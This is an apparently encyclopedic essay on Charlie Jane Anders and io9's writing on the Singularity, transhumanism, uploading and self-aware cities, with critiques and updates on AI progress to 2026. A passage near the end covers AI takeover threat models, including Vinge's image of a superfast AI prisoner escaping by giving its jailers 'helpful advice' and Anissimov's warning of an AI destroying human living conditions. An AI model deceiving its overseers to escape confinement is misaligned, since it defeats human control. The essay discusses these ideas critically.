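# Charlie Jane Anders at io9: Artificial Intelligence, the Singularity and Futurism, 2008 to 2016

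## What io9 was, and the argument it was built on

Charlie Jane Anders is an American novelist and journalist who helped start io9, a website about science, science fiction and the future. She wrote and edited there from 2007 to 2016. Gawker Media, the blog company that Nick Denton founded, launched the site on 2 January 2008 with the journalist Annalee Newitz as editor. io9 published news about spaceflight and genetics alongside television recaps and book criticism. It also covered conscious machines, copying minds into computers, and the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee.

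Anders came to io9 from fiction. Her first novel, *Choir Boy*, came out in 2005, and she had worked for several years with Newitz, her partner, on a small magazine called *Other*. She called io9 the best day job in the world, but still a day job, in Lightspeed's interview *Charlie Jane Anders* (2016). She stopped writing fiction for about six months around the launch, then resumed. In 2012 she won a Hugo, one of science fiction's main awards, for "Six Months, Three Days", a story about two clairvoyants who disagree over whether the future is fixed.

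### A futurist blog with science in it

Newitz was a contributing editor at *Wired* in 2007 when Gawker's managing editor, Lockhart Steele, suggested coffee in San Francisco. Steele wanted a smart blog about science fiction and the future. Newitz told the story on io9 (2013) for the site's fifth birthday, and remembered thinking the offer sounded too good to be true. Newitz at first pictured something like a blog version of Comic-Con, the big fan convention. In the talks that followed, Denton kept saying he wanted art and futurism as well, as Newitz recalled when io9 interviewed both founders for its tenth anniversary.

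In a farewell post on io9, Newitz described Denton's wish for "a beacon of optimistic futurism", full of beautiful art and ideas. Futurism ordinarily means forecasting future technology and society, but Denton seems to have used the word more loosely, for something closer to an outlook.

Newitz's condition was that the site cover science as heavily as science fiction. In Locus' *Spotlight on* series, Newitz described pushing hard for that even split. Denton was doubtful at first but agreed. The model was *Omni*, a glossy American magazine of the 1970s and 1980s that printed speculative science alongside short stories. Newitz had loved it when young, and Anders remembered the two of them talking about it constantly.

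Gawker hired Newitz in May 2007, and Newitz began trying out writers on a private site. Anders was the first hire. The entertainment writer Kevin Kelly and the freelancer Graeme McMillan joined them, and the group posted for an audience of Denton, a few Gawker staff and one another. Anders put this period of "blogging in the dark" at almost six months, while Newitz counted three months of constant posting. Both could be right if the early months went mostly on planning and trials, and Anders told Lightspeed that the work began in mid-2007 and reached full pace that autumn. By launch day the site already had hundreds of posts.

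Denton had wanted to call the site Futurista, but somebody else held the address. Gordon Lyon, the programmer behind the network tool Nmap, had a spare domain, io9.com. The owner before Lyon had used it for pornographic spam, and Google was still penalising it, so for several months people had trouble finding the site. Newitz made up a meaning for the name, in which io9s were brain implants of the 2070s that showed users vivid possible futures and drove so many of them mad that governments banned the implants.

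Neither founder expected io9 to last more than a year. It started with three full-time staff. Five years later it had eight staff and 5.2 million readers a month. By mid-2014 it had fourteen staff and 15 million readers worldwide.

Anders was senior associate editor in the launch notice, Laughing Squid's *Gawker Launches io9, A New Science Fiction Blog*, and deputy editor on a later io9 staff page. In January 2015 Newitz became editor of Gizmodo, Gawker's technology site, and the two founders began folding io9 into it. Newitz's website, Techsploitation, dates the merger to 2016 in *We came from the future*, but earlier evidence points to 2015. Newitz's farewell post of 30 November 2015 said the work had been under way since January, and the two sites became one in December. Newitz left for the technology site Ars Technica, and Anders ran io9 until 26 April 2016. Her successor, Rob Bricken,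 gave the same month in his leaving post, io9's *Fare Thee Well, Space Travelers*. The Chicago Review of Books' *Charlie Jane Anders's Next Novel Is Even More Ambitious* (2016) also gave that month, and said she left to concentrate on a second novel for the publisher Tor.

Most copies of io9 posts on gizmodo.com no longer carry a byline, so their authors can be identified only from the text, a signed reprint or a later citation. The culture site HiLobrow, for instance, reprints several essays under Anders's name, including one on self-aware cities, but many other posts can be safely attributed only to io9.

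### The Singularity, transhumanism and uploading

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the Singularity its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He argued that technology would soon create something more intelligent than people, which would then drive progress and create still greater intelligences, each on a shorter timescale than the last, until human models of the future stopped working. He saw four ways it might start: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up", people could join themselves closely enough to machines, or biologists could improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought rapid invention without superhuman intelligence would not count as a Singularity and would only produce a glut of technical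 riches that nobody properly absorbed. His first printed piece on the subject appeared in *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He argued from long exponential trends, especially in the price of computing, and predicted the Singularity for 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines and so take part in the change. Vinge was far less sure that humans would have any part in what followed, and he listed extinction as one possibility. Kurzweil's website nevertheless reprints Vinge's essay, under the title *What is the Singularity?* (1993).

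Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The Singularity is a prediction rather than a view about what people should do, and a person can accept either idea without the other. The two overlap in two of Vinge's routes, joining people to computers and improving the brain biologically.

Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs as software. It would require a sufficiently detailed scan of the brain and a computer able to run the result, and it would work only if a mind does not depend on living tissue. Vinge reported that participants in a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines broadly agreed that it does not, but disagreed about hardware. Most thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons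 do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. Even if the copy were perfect, it would be unclear whether the software was the same person or somebody very like them.

### The founding thesis

Anders set out the argument behind the site in a farewell post on io9. Denton, she wrote, had wanted a site with something to say, and he believed that science fiction was mainstream popular culture. She and Newitz worked this up into a thesis with four steps:

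1. Scientific and technological discoveries have made the present a science-fictional era. In some sense, science fiction has come true.
2. Science fiction is therefore uniquely qualified to comment on the present, and is the only popular culture that reflects it accurately.
3. The genre has already gone mainstream. Everybody in 2007 was talking about *Lost*, *Battlestar Galactica*, *Star Wars*, Batman and the novels of William Gibson, and knowing about them was part of basic cultural literacy.
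4. So it is pointless to treat science fiction as the property of one group. Work that panders to hardcore fans will probably fail, and nostalgia is a waste of time in a genre that should be about the future.

Anders cited the discovery of planets around other stars and the sequencing of individual people's DNA as evidence that science fiction had come true. That claim is easy to accept in the loose sense she gave it, but the conclusion she drew from it is much harder to accept. A writer who put a pocket telephone into a story in 1950 got the object right, but may not have understood what such telephones would do to friendship or politics. Readers also tend to remember the correct predictions. A fair test of the genre would also have to count the many stories that had moon colonies and household robots by the year 2000, and Anders offered no such count.

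The word "uniquely" conflicts with the rest of the thesis. If ordinary life now contains what used to be science fiction, then any honest crime drama or family novel set in the present will contain it too, and science fiction will no longer be the only genre that can describe the age.

io9 had supplied counter-examples of its own at the launch. The unsigned manifesto, io9's *Addicted to the Future*, complained that *Star Trek* was still a prisoner of the Cold War and that Superman was still an old-fashioned small-town white boy. These are two of the most famous properties in science fiction, and on io9's account neither had much to tell the readers of 2008 about their own time. The manifesto had warmer words for Iain M. Banks, Octavia Butler and Gibson, because they dealt with the future consequences of present-day science and politics. That is a better foundation than resemblance. It credits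 particular writers for particular work, though, and so it cannot support a claim about the whole genre.

Vinge's essay raises a different worry, that science fiction may have least to offer where change is greatest. He thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were perhaps the first to feel the Singularity coming, and that their most careful extrapolations ended at "an opaque wall across the future". This doesn't contradict Anders's claim, which was about science fiction as comment on the present. But if Vinge was right, a site guided by science fiction gets no special authority from the genre on whether or when machines will surpass people.

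A more modest version of the thesis holds up. Science-fiction writers are practiced at inventing a device and then asking who uses it and who pays for it, and someone who has read many such stories may notice more when a real device appears. Newitz came close to saying this in a second manifesto, published on io9 in 2014, which described stories of alternate worlds as thought experiments that prepare people for large changes. This is a good reason to read science fiction, though not to read it instead of history or economics.

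The conclusion that science fiction belongs to everyone hardly depends on the claim that the genre has special insight. If millions of people already enjoy science fiction, an editor has good reason to write for all of them. Anders told Lightspeed that Gibson's readers were a wider group than convention-goers, and io9's growth suggests that she and Denton judged the audience correctly.

The prediction that pandering to fans would probably fail held up less well. In her farewell post, Anders complained of "tons" of films, series and comics that seemed to exist only to cash in on fond memories, and she mocked *Star Trek Into Darkness* for copying as much of *The Wrath of Khan* as it could. The question of who owned science fiction had also changed. In 2007 the founders mostly wanted stories to stop catering to people who had memorised every old episode. By 2016 Anders was writing about people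 who tried to keep others out, through the "Fake Geek Girl" meme, rape and death threats against women who gave opinions on comics, and organised slates in the Hugo voting. She concluded that it was now twice as important to insist that science fiction was for everybody. The founders had argued as if the genre's popularity settled who owned it, but evidently it had not.

### Loving and criticising the same film

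The thesis showed most clearly in the site's daily mix of science and science fiction. Anders's own examples were flybys of Saturn's moon Titan and advances in biotechnology, which appeared on the same page as articles about Butler and *Star Trek*. She thought Newitz's science coverage gave the idea of science fiction come true much of its weight. The science coverage also drew readers who could correct the staff. When Newitz mentioned a Maya "empire" in passing in an article about the Inca economy, Charles Mann, the author of the history *1491*, explained in the comments why scholars speak of a Maya civilisation instead.

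Anders told io9 in the anniversary interview that she was proudest of the site's habit of enjoying popular culture while harshly criticising its flaws, without making readers choose between the two. Her most famous essay was a deadpan analysis of the second *Transformers* film, a noisy blockbuster, as great avant-garde art. But she illustrated the principle with *Avatar*, James Cameron's 2009 film about a human soldier, Jake Sully, who operates an alien body by remote link and ends up leading the aliens, the Na'vi, against his own side.

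Anders reviewed *Avatar* and later described her review as largely positive. A couple of days after it appeared, Newitz published "When Will White People Stop Making Movies Like 'Avatar'?" Newspaper Rock's *White guilt in Avatar* (2009) reproduced long passages of Newitz's essay on 20 December. Newitz left open whether the film was racist but argued that it was a fantasy about race from a white point of view. In Newitz's account, the white hero of such films discovers his part in destroying a people, joins them, fights his old comrades and finally leads the people he joined. Newitz thought this last step revealed the fantasy, because the hero sheds his guilt but keeps his privilege. Newitz added that Sully never learns what being a Na'vi is like, because he can always switch back.

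Readers objected at once. One commenter at Newspaper Rock said Newitz could not have seen the whole film. The ending does count against the remark about switching back, since Sully's mind passes into the Na'vi body for good, but it doesn't answer the complaint that he leads the Na'vi. On 26 December, Duck of Minerva's *Pandora’s Balks* (2009) called Newitz and the film critic Armand White "way off base", granting that *Avatar* was corny but doubting that it was imperialist. That reply fits White better than Newitz, who criticized the wish to lead the people one has wronged.

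The two posts are a slightly imperfect illustration of the principle, because each gave a different writer's view and a reader who saw only one got only half. Still, a site that existed to please fans would have had an obvious reason not to run Newitz's essay in the film's opening week. io9 ran it then, under a headline that, as Newitz remembered, upset a lot of white people.

### Hope without a forecast

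Newitz said in the anniversary interview that the founders wanted to give readers a future that "wasn't completely silly but that wasn't hopeless and dystopian". Newitz saw science and science fiction as parts of one project to improve reality for as many people as possible. The tone varied within those limits. The launch manifesto promised to act as a watchdog against people who sell shoddy visions of tomorrow, such as the claim that work as we know it is about to end. It also warned that the future would not always be a happy place. Five years later, io9's *What It Means to Love the Future* imagined a world where both humanity and the planet had survived, and ended by telling readers that things were going to be awesome.

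A forecaster names an event and a time, preferably with a probability, so that other people can score the forecast afterwards. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 meets most of that description. Newitz wanted futurism to alter events, and wrote in the 2014 manifesto that its point "isn't just to describe what comes next — it's to change it". A hopeful picture of the future can do this even if it is unlikely, provided that it moves somebody to act. The danger is that people start to treat it as a prediction. The editorial acknowledged this risk when it described the site's science writers as trying "not to confuse hopes with evidence", but Newitz also wrote in the manifesto that the weirdest notions about the future often turn out to be right, and gave no figures for their track record.

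## What io9 published about the Singularity and transhumanism

io9 wrote about the Singularity from its first months, usually by way of a novel, an author or a convention panel. Despite the missing bylines, it is certain that Newitz wrote two of the most important posts, a primer and a critical essay, both from 2010. The science-fiction blog Futurismic named Newitz as the essay's author at the time, in *Nerd rapture, redux*, and the essay in turn calls the primer "my backgrounder".

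No signed io9 post by Anders on Kurzweil or life extension has come to light, and none of the eight io9 essays that HiLobrow reprints under her name is about the Singularity. The nearest thing is a remark she made at the South by Southwest festival, evidently in 2011, which io9 reported in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of social media?* Anders said futurists used to worry that social media would split people into many separate selves. "But now it seems that the opposite has happened," she said, because those selves had become too closely linked.

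### What counts as a Singularity

Newitz's primer, *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?*, was online by 10 May 2010, when a blogger quoted it in *A futurist post* (2010). Newitz defined a singularity as the moment when a civilisation changes so much that earlier generations could not understand its rules and technologies. To illustrate this, Newitz asked readers to imagine explaining the internet to somebody in the year 1200. By this definition, the industrial revolution might also have been a singularity.

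Newitz named three technologies that might bring the next singularity: AI, molecular machines that copy themselves, and genetic engineering, which was the most transhumanist of the three. Newitz cited the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, who thought a child born in 2010 might live to 150 or even 500. Newitz also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that people would download their brains into computers any time soon. The singularity, Newitz remarked, always seems to be "just a few decades off".

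The novelist Catherynne Valente used the word even more broadly. io9 quoted her in *We Don't Need Your Stupid A.I. to Have a Good Singularity*, an undated post that is probably a little older than the primer, where Newitz mentions her argument as recent. Valente argued that there are many singularities and that people keep pushing through them. Some are personal, such as finding yourself divorced when you had expected to be married for life. Others are political, such as waking up to find that the Soviet Union has gone. She called AI "such an easy answer" to the question of what the big one would be. She thought it would more likely be an advance that nobody can yet think about, as strange as the internet would have been to a seventeenth-century Irish potato farmer. io9's writer agreed, and used a rude word for people who insist on particular technologies.

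Valente was right that people who expect one great break in history tend to overlook the breaks they have already lived through. The statistician Cosma Shalizi even argued, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and had ended by the close of 1918. But all these examples leave out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered essential. Someone who gets divorced can understand the change afterwards and ask others who have been through it. Vinge picked out AI because it would change who does the inventing. Valente thought AI was too obvious an answer, but so far it looks like the better guess, since it has unsettled people more than any other technology since 2010.

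The same confusion ran through a panel at Worldcon, the annual world science-fiction convention, which io9 reported in *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?* This was probably the 2009 convention in Montreal, because io9 introduced one speaker, Robert Charles Wilson, as the author of a novel published that summer. The panel discussed a popular analogy for the Singularity. If you brought Socrates to Worldcon, he would more or less understand what was going on, but a goldfish never would. A person from today would be like the goldfish in a world after the Singularity.

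The novelist Jo Walton called this a loaded example, because Socrates was extraordinary and a random Greek of his era might struggle much more. That is a fair criticism of the Socrates half of the comparison, but the random Greek could still learn the language, ask questions and catch up after a few years, which the goldfish could not do. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand dog-years, would arrive at any human insight, and he thought the strangest machines would differ from people in kind as well as speed. Nobody knows whether a mind can be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a goldfish's. A creature with language and writing may be able to follow almost any explanation if it gets enough time, in which case the future would baffle us only in the way Worldcon would baffle the random Greek.

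### The trouble for novelists

Walton worried mainly about fiction, because some people believed so firmly in something like Vinge's opaque wall that they thought writers could no longer set stories in the future. She called this idea the "turd in the punchbowl" of science fiction. She granted that Vinge had written excellent novels under that constraint, but compared it to the sonnet form, which poets wouldn't want to use for every poem.

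Another panelist, Christopher Carson, complained that the science-fiction shelves now held nothing but "transhuman science fiction or urban fantasy". His complaint is hard to reconcile with Walton's. If transhuman stories were filling the shops, writers could imagine such futures, and the problem was that too many of them imagined the same one.

Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, had already changed his mind on this point. According to io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, he used to mock the Singularity, and he was still annoyed that a "middle-brow popularizer" like Kurzweil had written a best-seller about it. Then he read *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's 2005 novel, and saw how many stories the idea made possible. Stross was writing about a future that other writers kept saying was too strange for anyone to write about.

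The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* lists several tricks for this. A writer can show the change through someone it passes by, or through an animal whose intelligence has risen only part of the way. The story can also stop just before the takeoff. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters skip the event in suspended time and find everyone else gone. In *Digital Rapture Is Mind-Expanding Science Fiction At Its Finest*, a review io9 reprinted, Anastasia Klimchynskaya wrote that such stories let readers think about possibilities before they become fact. She also admitted that the last few in the anthology were so dense that she struggled to parse them.

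Walton's objection is reasonable as a complaint about literary fashion but much weaker as a claim about what writers can do. It has no bearing on whether the Singularity is coming. Recent progress in AI has left the objection about as strong as it was. A novelist can still set a book in 2060, although leaving AI out would now look odd.

### Whether it will happen

Walton also denied that the Singularity would happen. She told the panel that it was a completely mistaken concept and that "we've made no real progress towards it". She argued that believers extrapolate badly, like someone who notes that people could travel at 30 miles an hour a hundred years ago and 400 fifty years ago, and concludes that they should now be travelling at the speed of light.

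The joke exaggerates what an extrapolator would say. Going from 30 to 400 miles an hour is roughly a thirteenfold increase, and another such increase gives about 5,300. At that rate the speed of light would still be more than two centuries away. But Walton's point still holds, because airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Growth can continue for decades and then stop, and the people extrapolating from it may have no warning.

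Vinge was open to this criticism because he based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but his argument for the event itself was different. It came from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design its own successor. A faster aeroplane cannot do this. Vinge added that no law would stop the process, because every advance in automation is so valuable economically and militarily that banning it would only ensure that someone else made it first.

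Vinge also described what would follow if the Singularity did not happen. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". This period would probably seem like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. Vinge returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his bibliography.

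The argument resumed in 2011, and Futurismic covered it in *Singularity beef, day 2*. Stross had published a sceptical essay, and Alex Knapp, who wrote for *Forbes*, supported him. Knapp argued that much of human thinking was still a mystery and that nobody could yet quantify the difference between human and machine intelligence. He called it "magical thinking" to suppose that engineers could simply work around this ignorance, and later apologised for the phrase. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, replied that engineers had not needed to copy a bird to make an aeroplane or a fish to make a submarine. At the time this showed only that copying the brain might be unnecessary, and Anissimov had no working alternative to point to. Engineers have since built one, today's AI models, by training large networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, though they still have no full theory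 of how people think.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, raised a subtler objection in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with io9 writer George Dvorsky that the site published around 2014. Naam accepted that machines smarter than people were possible in principle, but thought they would be much harder to build than enthusiasts believed. He also doubted that machines' self-improvement would keep accelerating. He argued that on many hard problems, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear progress, and that drug development had slowed even as its tools improved. A machine twice as smart as a person could not necessarily make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming infinite intelligence. It would be enough for machines to go fairly quickly from nothing to a level that was "pretty damned high", and many narrow but powerful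 systems could do that without human-like general reasoning. The two agreed that the word "Singularity" had come to mean too many things to be very useful.

The evidence since then counts strongly against Walton. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI. In the same month the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an old problem in the theory of quantum computing. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that the startup's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Even mathematicians who dislike this kind of work accept that AI can now solve major problems. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal did so in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), while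 arguing that the real goal of mathematics is understanding.

The more important change for Good's argument is inside the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. This is an early, partial form of the loop he described, with people still directing it. Naam's doubt about how fast the loop can run has not been settled. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains. AI could plausibly speed up that part of the work. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and adding more of it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which take time to produce however good the software is.

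People who follow the subject closely still disagree about timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after that piece, Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel's forecast falls just inside Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, while Erdil's median is about ten years after it. Both forecasts are hard to reconcile with the claim that there has been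 no real progress. Walton could still be right that no sudden, incomprehensible break will come, since AI might go on improving for decades without one.

### Who would benefit, and how well it would work

io9's writers were generally more interested in what a Singularity would be like to live in. Rucker's novel *Postsingular* (2007) has two of them, and the unsigned review *Postsingular Is Rudy Rucker's Wildest Ride Yet*, probably from around the site's launch, found both unpleasant in ways that seemed "much more realistic than the candy-floss vision" of some futurists.

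In the first, a maniac releases tiny self-aware machines that eat the Earth's living matter and scan people into Vearth, a virtual copy of the planet. Only people in the right political party get uploaded as conscious minds, and simulations stand in for everybody else. Vearth also runs short of processing power, and its trees turn into crude blocks of pixels. Uploaded people merge their programs to produce children, who leave even less power for those already there. Class divisions become worse than on the real Earth, with some people stuck in low-resolution homes.

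An engineer reverses all this and covers the world with a second kind of machine, which links everything and everybody in one network. Spam and viruses soon overrun it. Political advertisements pop up in front of people out for a walk, anyone can see anyone else naked at any time, and some people become addicted to a giant AI that uses their brains for extra processing and gives them a high in return.

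The novel's picture of class among uploads rests on a sound premise, though a comic novel can't show that any of this would happen. Running a mind as software would use computing power, and somebody would have to pay for it. Whoever controlled the supply could decide how fast a person thought or how much of the world that person saw, whereas poor people today at least see the same physical world as rich people.

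Uploading might not work at all. The biologist Athena Andreadis, whom Futurismic quoted at length, argued that large parts of the brain exist to interpret signals from the body, and that a mind cut off from those signals could misjudge the world to the point of hallucination. An advocate can reply that the computer could simulate the body too, but Andreadis thought that would require something close to a simulated universe, which somebody could then unplug. In io9's review of the uploading film *Transcendence*, titled *Transcendence Has Some Of The Dumbest Smart People We've Ever Seen*, the unnamed critic wished the film had spent more time on whether the copy of its dying hero was really him. AI's recent successes do little to settle whether uploading would work or whether the copy would be the same person, because engineers achieved them without scanning anybody's brain.

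At Worldcon, Wilson raised the problem of fairness by asking, "How would the Singularity work in Darfur?" Darfur is the region of western Sudan where a war that began in 2003 had killed several hundred thousand people and driven millions from their homes. Walton described a smaller version of the problem, in which the first 100,000 people to get the internet in their heads would have great trouble upgrading later and be left with an outdated computer there. The heroine of Madeline Ashby's novel *Company Town* has no implants, and Ashby explained in io9's *Brace Yourself* that lacking the one that would control her seizures marks her as poor. Ashby expected people to hand more and more decisions to AI because that is easier than "the hard work of democracy".

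Anders wrote about the subject in a short story, *Rager in Space*, which Lightspeed has published. Computers become superintelligent when the heroine, Sion, is five, and then nearly all of them stop working. A self-driving car kills her dog, the economy collapses, and by the time she is grown up millions of people are working off their debts inside the Appalachian mountains. A ship's AI eventually tells her that the machines never broke down. They had met alien AIs who were "way cooler than the human race" and lost interest in humans. The joke depends on a serious possibility, that superintelligence could arrive and do nothing for us.

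The site's most direct statement of this kind of doubt was Newitz's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*. Newitz once met a believer who said that eating potato chips after the Singularity would bring sublime ecstasy. Newitz compared this to the Heaven of Sunday school, full of "turbo versions" of everything people already love, and argued that real technologies solve some problems and create others that nobody foresaw. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved to resist it. Pamphleteers of the industrial age promised leisure for everyone, but when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he found lives ruined by pollution and factory work. Newitz concluded that readers should distrust any story in which today's problems disappear and no new ones replace them.

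The essay doesn't support its title, because showing that the Singularity wouldn't be Heaven doesn't show that it won't happen. Newitz also exaggerated in writing that penicillin left people "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long run. Resistant bacteria are a serious problem, but doctors still routinely cure infections that were often fatal in 1930. And a superhuman intelligence, unlike penicillin, might work on its own side effects. That is probably the best answer an optimist can give to Newitz, though it assumes that the machine would want to do so.

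Newitz's criticism that belief in the Singularity is religious fits some believers better than others. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress", and describes a promised future without poverty, disease or want. The criticism applies fully to that vision. It hardly applies to Vinge, who wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad" and that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, or to Anissimov, whose warning appears in Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity*. Anissimov argued that people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, and that a powerful AI could destroy those conditions by accident, much as people wipe out other species while pursuing their own aims. He thought an AI would respect human preferences only if somebody did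 the hard work of designing it to do so.

Kyle Munkittrick, another writer on transhumanism, replied that an AI on a closed network would be stuck there, and that even a brilliant one would need humans to carry out its plans. He found it preposterous that the scientists who built it would let it trick them. Vinge had already answered the first point in 1993 by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and would eventually escape by giving them "helpful advice." AI companies later connected their models to the internet themselves, so little trickery was needed. Munkittrick was more convincing when he said that no AI could restructure the economy overnight.

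The optimists' best evidence on fairness is falling prices. Naam observed that mobile phones had gone from science fiction to almost everyone on the planet in a few years. AI is getting cheaper even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. If that continues, somebody in Darfur with a phone may soon be able to consult a better doctor than most rich people could in 2010. But cheap AI would not give that person a say in what it is used for, or stop the militias from using it too.

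This progress has therefore overturned Walton's objection but made Wilson's and Newitz's more urgent. Newitz wanted people to stop preparing for paradise and work out in advance how to prevent the worst side effects. Anissimov asked for much the same thing, though he took the Singularity far more seriously.

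## What Anders wrote about machine minds and robots

Few of the pieces Anders signed at io9 deal with the Singularity, but she wrote one long essay, published on 23 August 2010, about how the first thinking machine might come about. HiLobrow reprinted it three days later and introduced it with the question "Could self-aware cities be the first forms of artificial intelligence?" In the reprint, *Into the Void (8)*, Anders began with an older speculation that the Internet might wake up and become the first real AI. She suspected that this was more likely to happen to cities, which she considered more chaotic because people live, work and find their way around in them.

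### How a city might wake up

She began with the smart city, which runs its transport, power, buildings and services through linked sensors and software. IBM was promoting the idea of connecting a city's systems so that buildings could power up and down as needed and lighting could waste less electricity. In its invitation to a conference in March 2010, IBM promised that cities and buildings could "operate like living organisms". Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was already building Songdo, a new South Korean city that computer networks would control completely. Cisco's chief globalisation officer, Wim Elfrink, said that buildings, cars and energy would all be connected.

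According to one forecast, China would need 221 cities of more than a million people by 2025. Anders imagined companies like Cisco building one instant city after another, each "more sophisticated and more self-aware" than the last. Phones and smart objects would add to the network. Adam Greenfield, who had written a book about computers disappearing into everyday things, was sure that cities in the developed world would use all these devices to manage traffic or, "less happily", to show people tailored advertisements.

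Anders then considered whether the software running such a city could become a mind. It would have to optimise rubbish collection, electricity, public transport, parking, water and policing, among other things. Parking alone might require game theory to allocate spaces and match them with drivers. She thought the software might have to become steadily more inventive, until the result was "a fully self-aware city". An arcology, a whole city in a single enormous building, would have even harder problems with heating and waste, so she wondered whether one might become the first machine mind.

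Anders relied on a 2008 paper by AI researchers at George Mason University to explain what self-awareness requires. They proposed that a machine should attribute its experiences to a Self, an idealised abstraction that the system represents and that is neither the machine's body nor its software. Their design uses schemata, or general patterns, to represent knowledge and experiences, cognitive maps to organise the stored memories, and a model of mental states to represent the self.

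Anders saw an advantage for cities here. Every city has "its own identity and sense of self", she wrote, and this affects everything from urban planning to how people use parking and electricity. Programmers would try to give their systems some of that identity, and a good planning system would need to know how the city had grown. A computer that identified with its city might therefore acquire a sense of personal history. Her argument implies that the Internet as a whole has no such identity to pass on.

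Anders wrote that a city waking up was no more far-fetched than the Internet doing so. But she thought a city would be a great candidate only if AI turned out to need experience of large numbers of people and an awareness of being a unique entity.

### Metropolis, Robot City and a speech about traffic

Between the smart cities and the George Mason paper, Anders discussed many works of science fiction, in keeping with io9's habit of covering science and science fiction together. She started with the robot revolutionary in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* and went on to Isaac Asimov's Robot City. She noted that virtual worlds, from *Tron* to *The Matrix*, are nearly always urban. In the comic *The Authority*, a man linked to whatever city he is in wears Tokyo as a battlesuit to fight a sentient Cleveland from the future. The *Doctor Who* novel *Transit* has a self-aware railway.

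This is weak evidence. The examples show that writers like to put machine minds in cities, but they put most other things there too. Few of her examples are about a city that thinks. Lang's robot is a single machine in the shape of a woman, and the inhabitants of Robot City are separate robots. (Asimov lent his name to the Robot City novels, but others wrote them.) The railway and the angry Cleveland are closer to her subject, but the writers who imagined them didn't have to make them work.

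In the television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, Catherine Weaver, a machine posing as the head of a technology company, considers how randomly people obey traffic rules. Anders commented that trying to predict or even understand such behaviour would be a major step towards AI. Engineers did find this problem very hard, but driverless taxis now make these predictions on real streets. They even keep a simple model of themselves, with their own size, position and speed, which they need to steer. Hardly anybody thinks they are conscious, so coping with unpredictable people evidently doesn't require consciousness.

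### Whose identity is it?

The argument from ever more creative algorithms has the same difficulty. In 2011 San Francisco, where Anders lives, began tackling its parking problem with sensors and a simple rule that raised meter prices on blocks more than 80 per cent full and cut them on blocks less than 60 per cent full. Other problems need far more inventive software, but a program can be very good at searching for a better bus timetable without being aware that it is searching. Machine consciousness would mean awareness, including self-awareness, and Anders gave no reason why skill at a task should turn into that.

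A reader made this objection under *The Living City*, Mudede's reply to the essay, which appeared on the website of the Seattle newspaper *The Stranger*. The reader wrote that something can be highly complex "and still dumb as a rock". Another commenter expected Wall Street's automated trading programs to become conscious first, because each of them is always trying to predict the others. That argument is much the same as Anders's and about as convincing. If it applies equally well to a stock exchange, it gives no reason to think cities are more likely to become conscious.

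When Anders asked whether cities would be "alive", Charles Mudede complained that people who talk about a living city immediately think of a mammal with a big brain. He thought a city would have to be alive in the way a bacterium is long before anyone could discuss whether it thinks. But AI has since become good at reasoning without a metabolism, so life in that sense doesn't have to come before intelligence. It might still have to come before consciousness, as some philosophers believe.

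The step about identity is the weakest. New Orleans has an identity because its residents, and many other people, think of it in a certain way, but that does not give its traffic software an idea of itself. The George Mason researchers were describing a self inside the system, to which the system attributes its own experiences. A city's software might record that a pump had failed, but it would attribute the failure to the pump. To meet the researchers' standard, it would have to treat the failure as its own experience.

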